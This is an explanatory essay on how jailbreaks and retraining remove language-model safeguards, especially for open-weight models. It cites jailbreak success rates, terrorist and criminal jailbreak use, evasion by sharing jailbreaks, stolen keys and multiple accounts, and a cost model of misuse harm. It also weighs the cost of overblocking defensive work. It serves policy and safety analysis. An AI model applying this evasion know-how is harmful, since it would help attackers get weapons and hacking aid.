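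Trying to jailbreak a model takes no hardware and little skill. Markus Gaasedelen had to build new measuring tools before he could attack the Xbox One, whereas Gleave was surprised to find that many of the most effective techniques against models "aren't technical at all". Most people who try to jailbreak the best-defended models still fail. But the developer faces far more attackers than Microsoft did, and if one of them publishes a jailbreak that works, others can use it.

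### When the owner holds everything

An open-weight developer has to do its safety work before the release. Once the weights are public, AISI writes, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that those safeguards included refusal training and systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who runs their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the refusal training is sure to come with the model.

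Refusal training alone gives little protection, though a model can seem safe to a company that tests it only with direct requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that simple jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The problem persists in newer models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% of those made with a jailbreak.

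Anthropic got a similar result for GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison needs some caution, but FAR.AI's results point the same way.

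### Is this like a flaw in the boot ROM?

The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies people already have, just as Apple can't repair a boot ROM flaw in iPhones it has already sold. Apple could correct the flaw behind checkm8 only in later chips, and an open-weight developer can likewise strengthen only its next model.

The comparison fails in other ways, and each makes the open-weight developer's position worse. An iPhone owner needed somebody to find a flaw and write an exploit for it, whereas the owner of an open-weight model can just retrain it. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a standard set of tests for resistance to such changes, cites research showing that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken refusals. Newer retraining methods adjust only a small part of the model, so people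 with modest equipment can use them.

Owners also had to jailbreak each iPhone separately, and with checkm8 they had to do it again after every restart. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and upload the result for anyone to download. Phones wear out or stop running new apps, but a copied file will work as well in ten years as it does today. Sony can at least keep a modified PlayStation off its network, whereas someone running an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer.

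Retraining is also one of the main reasons to publish weights. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open models, and adaptation often means retraining. Unlike Sony, which never meant PlayStation owners to replace its security software, an open-weight developer intends users to change the model but would like them to leave its safeguards in place.

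Developers who host their models can create the same problem by selling retraining as a service. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that retraining undid the safeguards on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight DeepSeek model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could screen customers' training data or close the service, but DeepSeek could do neither for copies people had already downloaded.

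### Can open weights resist retraining?

Some researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates malicious retraining while still training the model, so that it learns refusals that survive the attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) scales up these simulated attacks. A month earlier, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks defeat such defences. Longer or more varied simulations may help, but the attacker can choose a method after seeing the finished model and can keep trying in private.

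Gleave is more hopeful about leaving dangerous material out of the text the model first learns from. Retraining can still remove the model's refusals, but the model will lack much of the dangerous knowledge. OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models in this way. Developers could also train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part, then remove that part before release. Gleave thinks few companies filter their data because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. Testing the method costs much less than training a leading model. He estimates about $100,000 for a near-copy of one of Nvidia's small models and $2 million for a larger one.

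Filtering should work best for knowledge that is rare and separate from other knowledge, which makes biology a better candidate than hacking. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI reports that the model still matched Anthropic's restricted cyber model on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The cuts may have helped, since nobody outside Moonshot knows how good the model would have been without them. But someone who is good at programming and at carrying out long tasks already has much of what hacking requires, and the same seems true of a model.

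### How long does a restriction keep a capability scarce?

If an open-weight model can do what a hosted model refuses to do, an attacker no longer needs to jailbreak the hosted one. The value of a hosted model's safeguards therefore depends partly on how soon open-weight models match its capabilities.

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind hosted ones by finding the hosted model that an open model equals and counting the time between them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability, and Barry applies a version of it to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI includes tests that it keeps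 private.

| Date | Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | best models since January | general | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 |
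| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | about 3 |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | cyber | about 5 |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind, whereas CAISI's put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even without meaning to, so private tests are probably the better guide to what an attacker would get.

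The lag also changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The gap grew because the hosted models had improved and no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A reasonable estimate is that hacking ability released behind safeguards becomes available without enforceable ones after about five months, with a likely range of four to seven. Anthropic released Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly the same hacking ability by AISI's measure, came out 148 days later. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks of that time.

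This estimate applies to simulated networks, and neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Open models can catch up on one skill and remain far behind on another. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that this earlier Moonshot model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in an average of 20. The lag for help with biological weapons could be quite different, and we can't determine it from the figures in the table.

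The cost of running an open model adds little delay. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models they roughly matched. An attacker who wants to avoid rented servers may have to wait longer, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

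### What five months are worth

Fasano and colleagues argue that safeguards on hosted models are worth the trouble even though attackers get the same ability a few months later, mainly because defenders can use those months. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

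Anthropic has an interest in showing that restricting its models was worthwhile. Finding a vulnerability is also only the start of repairing it. Gleave notes that some hospitals take over a year to install patches. Those hospitals would still be exposed when the five months ended. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

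Extra time is also less useful in some fields than in others. Programmers can rewrite old software in safer languages or prove parts of it correct, but, as Gleave points out, nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. A delay in biology still gives governments time to prepare, but preparing is likely to take years rather than months.

Supporters of open weights reply that the restriction also holds back defenders, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools too. This is a good argument for giving more defenders early access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access at once, because attackers would then have the tools before defenders had repaired anything.

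Anthropic had a more capable model by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, so defenders with early access to the newest hosted models could keep a lead of several months even though no single capability stayed scarce for long. A jailbreak shortens that lead. If somebody had published a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 a month after its release and Anthropic had been unable to block it, attackers would have gained almost four months of access. If Anthropic had blocked it within a week, attackers would have gained a week of access and kept any answers they had saved.

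## How many successful jailbreaks can a vendor tolerate?

If PlayStation owners can play copied games for a week, Sony loses roughly a week of sales to them. A week of access to a jailbroken model could cause no harm or a great deal, depending on who has it and what they want from it.

### What a failure costs

A simple formula describes the console maker's position well enough:

*piracy loss = modified consoles × lost sales per console*

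Suppose owners modify a million consoles and each one costs the maker $100 in sales, for a total loss of $100 million. (The numbers in this and the following examples are invented.) An owner may copy far more than $100 worth of games, but would never have bought most of them. If a patch or an awkward installation puts off half the owners, the loss falls to $50 million. No single owner accounts for much of the loss, so delay and inconvenience are enough to limit it. The maker also bears the loss itself, so it can decide how much piracy to tolerate.

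The formula for a language model has more terms:

*expected misuse harm = malicious users × chance of getting through × added capability × damage*

Added capability is how much the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success, compared with the best tool they could have used instead.

| Invented quantity | Online fraud | Mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users per year | 10,000 | 20 |
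| Chance that each gets through | 10% | 10% |
| Added chance that the attack succeeds | 20 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Damage from a successful attack | $5,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm per user who gets through | $1,000 | $10 million |

In this example, 20 weapon makers account for 20 times as much expected harm as 10,000 fraudsters. If society would accept $1 million of expected harm a year from each group, it could tolerate 1,000 successful fraudsters a year, but only one successful weapon maker every ten years.

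The ranking depends heavily on the damage figure, which is the hardest to estimate. If the damage were $100 million instead of $10 billion, the weapon column would come to $200,000 a year and fraud would be the bigger problem.

Experience doesn't help much with the rare case either. In the weapon column, the chance of a successful attack caused by the model is only 0.2% a year, so a developer could keep the same safeguards for 30 years and have a 94% chance of never seeing one. Sony, by contrast, can see piracy in its sales figures. The developer also has less reason to get the number right than Sony does, because other people would suffer most of the damage.

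### Sharing and slow fixes

The table assumes that each of the 20 would-be weapon makers has to find their own jailbreak, so about two get through. If they share jailbreaks, all 20 get through whenever any one of them succeeds, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sharing therefore raises the expected number who get through from 2 to nearly 18, even though the safeguard is no weaker and the attackers are no more skilled.

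Hobbyists can raise the chance further without meaning any harm. If 500 of them each have a 1% chance of finding the technique, and any who find it would publish it, the chance that it gets published is over 99%.

Some extremists already cooperate like this. DW cites two researchers who saw extremists share prompts and links to chatbot conversations, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Once a technique is public, the harm grows with the time until the developer blocks it. If one new weapon maker starts using it every ten days, at $10 million of expected harm each, the expected harm is $5 million if the developer blocks it after five days and $60 million if it takes 60 days. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, reports that jailbreaks usually last between a few days and a week. That is too short for a project that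 needs the model's help for months, but long enough for somebody who needs a few answers and can save them.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

The reports that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite about Boko Haram's jailbreak training come from a field study by Antonia Juelich, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study in detail.

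Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. They said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said that foreign operatives came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and that the lessons covered jailbreaking. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

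Both main factions also set up AI units, which ASIS International estimates had five to 20 people each. The units managed paid subscriptions on several platforms and answered questions from commanders. When a developer blocked an account, they moved to another.

This is fairly strong evidence that an organised terrorist group tried to get past safeguards and sometimes succeeded, since members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. It is much weaker evidence of how much the help mattered, because former members were relying on memory when they described practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich doesn't measure these gains or argue that AI enabled any attack that would not otherwise have happened. Some requests were also for general information that no safeguard would be expected to block.

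The study doesn't test whether the same methods would work today. Much of the training took place before developers began adding their current layers of safeguards in 2025.

The claim also became a little stronger when Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeated it. They write that some former members stated an "unequivocal willingness" to use chemical or biological weapons, while HSToday reports that some were open to mass-casualty weapons but that the group's use of AI remained conventional.

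### Criminals with AI agents

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks. They probably mean the case in *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, in which the security company Trend Micro describes a lone Russian-speaking fraudster who ran a political Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025 he used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to write posts, steal passwords and run a cryptocurrency fraud.

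The evidence that he used AI is excellent, because Trend Micro obtained 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini from March and April 2026. The results were modest. He broke into 29 administrator accounts on WordPress sites and one company, and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concludes that AI helped him work on a larger scale but did not guarantee large gains. (Another possible source for the claim is OpenAI (2025), which banned accounts that Russian-speaking criminal groups were apparently using to develop malware.)

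Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more damaging cases. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform.

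Anthropic can see what these users asked Claude to do, so its evidence of misuse is strong, but it can't see what they would have achieved without Claude. It also chose the most notable cases, so they aren't typical.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company may have missed some misuse.

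Attackers also jailbreak other developers' models. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that the security firm Malbear Labs found the attacker had used a DeepSeek agent. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so banning such an attacker from its own service wouldn't stop them.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. By 17 November, the list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), contained 289 attacks since 2023. It graded AI use as confirmed in 146 of them, and 57 had reports from at least two independent publishers. The number of listed attacks rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, though some of the increase may come from greater interest in the subject. The list is an unreliable guide to jailbreaks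 because it includes voice-cloning scams and other uses of AI that didn't require getting past a safeguard.

A small share of malicious users seems to carry out the most worrying activity, as the formula assumes. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and this was the best single predictor of a high risk score. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. Anthropic devised the risk score itself, and the score doesn't measure actual damage. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

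### Does the model's help add anything?

If an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model or an ordinary search, the jailbreak adds no capability and so causes no extra harm, however many people use it. Anthropic made this argument about Amazon's finding in June 2026.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Hughes and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime. It mostly helped people who could already program, who used it instead of copying code from web pages. Beginners got more from ready-made attack scripts. Many also joined for the company, which a jailbroken chatbot can't replace. However, Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that safeguards were limiting new harms, so safeguards may partly explain why AI added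 so little capability.

Anthropic's threat report concludes nearly the opposite, that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The two findings are partly compatible, because Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary forum users and published in March 2026, whereas Anthropic selected its most striking cases and included more recent ones, in which AI agents carried out much of the attack themselves. Google's assessments also changed that year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains for attackers, and the group titled its November update "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The forum study is probably still right about most beginners, but it's becoming a poor guide to what one capable person can do with an agent.

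A substitute can also be worse than the model it replaces. Anthropic found a researcher in a region it doesn't serve who was using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Its classifiers had kept this work off the stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards reduced what Claude added to the work, though they didn't stop it. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

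In another case, a platform for virologists automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. If that model is nearly as good as Claude, Anthropic's refusal achieves little.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that a jailbreak no longer makes a model's answers much worse. Cognitive Revolution reports that research at Anthropic found the same for newer models. In a test at ETH Zurich, however, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%.

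### Materials, skill and police

Someone with instructions for a weapon still needs the materials, the practical skill and a way to avoid arrest, so the invented table puts the chance that the model's help makes the difference at only one in 1,000. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by lone individuals, more than it will create new kinds of terrorism.

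One of Anthropic's cases shows a practical obstacle. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed.

Within hours, though, the group was asking Claude why. A model that helps with troubleshooting can help people overcome later obstacles as well as the first one. The people in Anthropic's weapons cases also had expertise and equipment already. Practical obstacles exclude most beginners, but the people who remain gain the most from a successful jailbreak. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the group, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

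Cyberattacks have fewer such obstacles, since the attacker needs no laboratory or rare materials and may live in a country that won't arrest them.

### The cost of blocking too much

The formula for misuse harm leaves out the value of the honest work that a safeguard blocks. Suppose a stricter cyber classifier stops five attackers a year, who would each have caused $1 million of expected harm, but also blocks 100,000 pieces of defensive work worth $100 each. It prevents $5 million of expected harm and blocks $10 million of defensive work. Some of that work would have fixed security flaws, so the classifier might make successful attacks more common.

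For weapons, the same 100,000 blocked requests could easily be justified. If each successful user causes an expected $10 million of harm, stopping two a year would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A developer can therefore reasonably accept far more false positives in biology than in programming, provided its estimate of the damage is roughly right.

Vetted access can reduce the burden on honest users. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in highly technical work. It also concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

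### When a higher price is enough

Microsoft aimed to make attacking the Xbox One too expensive to be worthwhile, and that aim also makes sense against ordinary fraud. FAR.AI estimates that finding a jailbreak for the best-defended models costs at least $14,200. Somebody who expects to make $1,000 from a jailbreak won't spend that much, and even a few hundred dollars would put off many people.

This works only if each attacker has to pay. If 1,000 fraudsters share a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, it costs them about $14 each. Attackers can also make somebody else pay by using stolen access keys. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from paying customers, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys when they found some. Requests made with a stolen key also look like the owner's, which makes a ban less useful.

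People who want to cause harm for its own sake don't weigh the price against a profit. A terrorist group with foreign backing and paid subscriptions could probably afford $14,200 and might consider it cheap.

Account bans have a similar limit. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker with one account has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. With ten accounts, the chance is about 84%. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days of Anthropic's ban, so an attacker with ten accounts is plausible.

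Making jailbreaks harder still helps somewhat against such people, because an attacker who needs more attempts gives the developer more chances to notice. But if one success could lead to mass deaths, the developer has to assume that somebody will eventually succeed, and plan for how quickly it can detect the jailbreak and what the attacker will be able to do by then.
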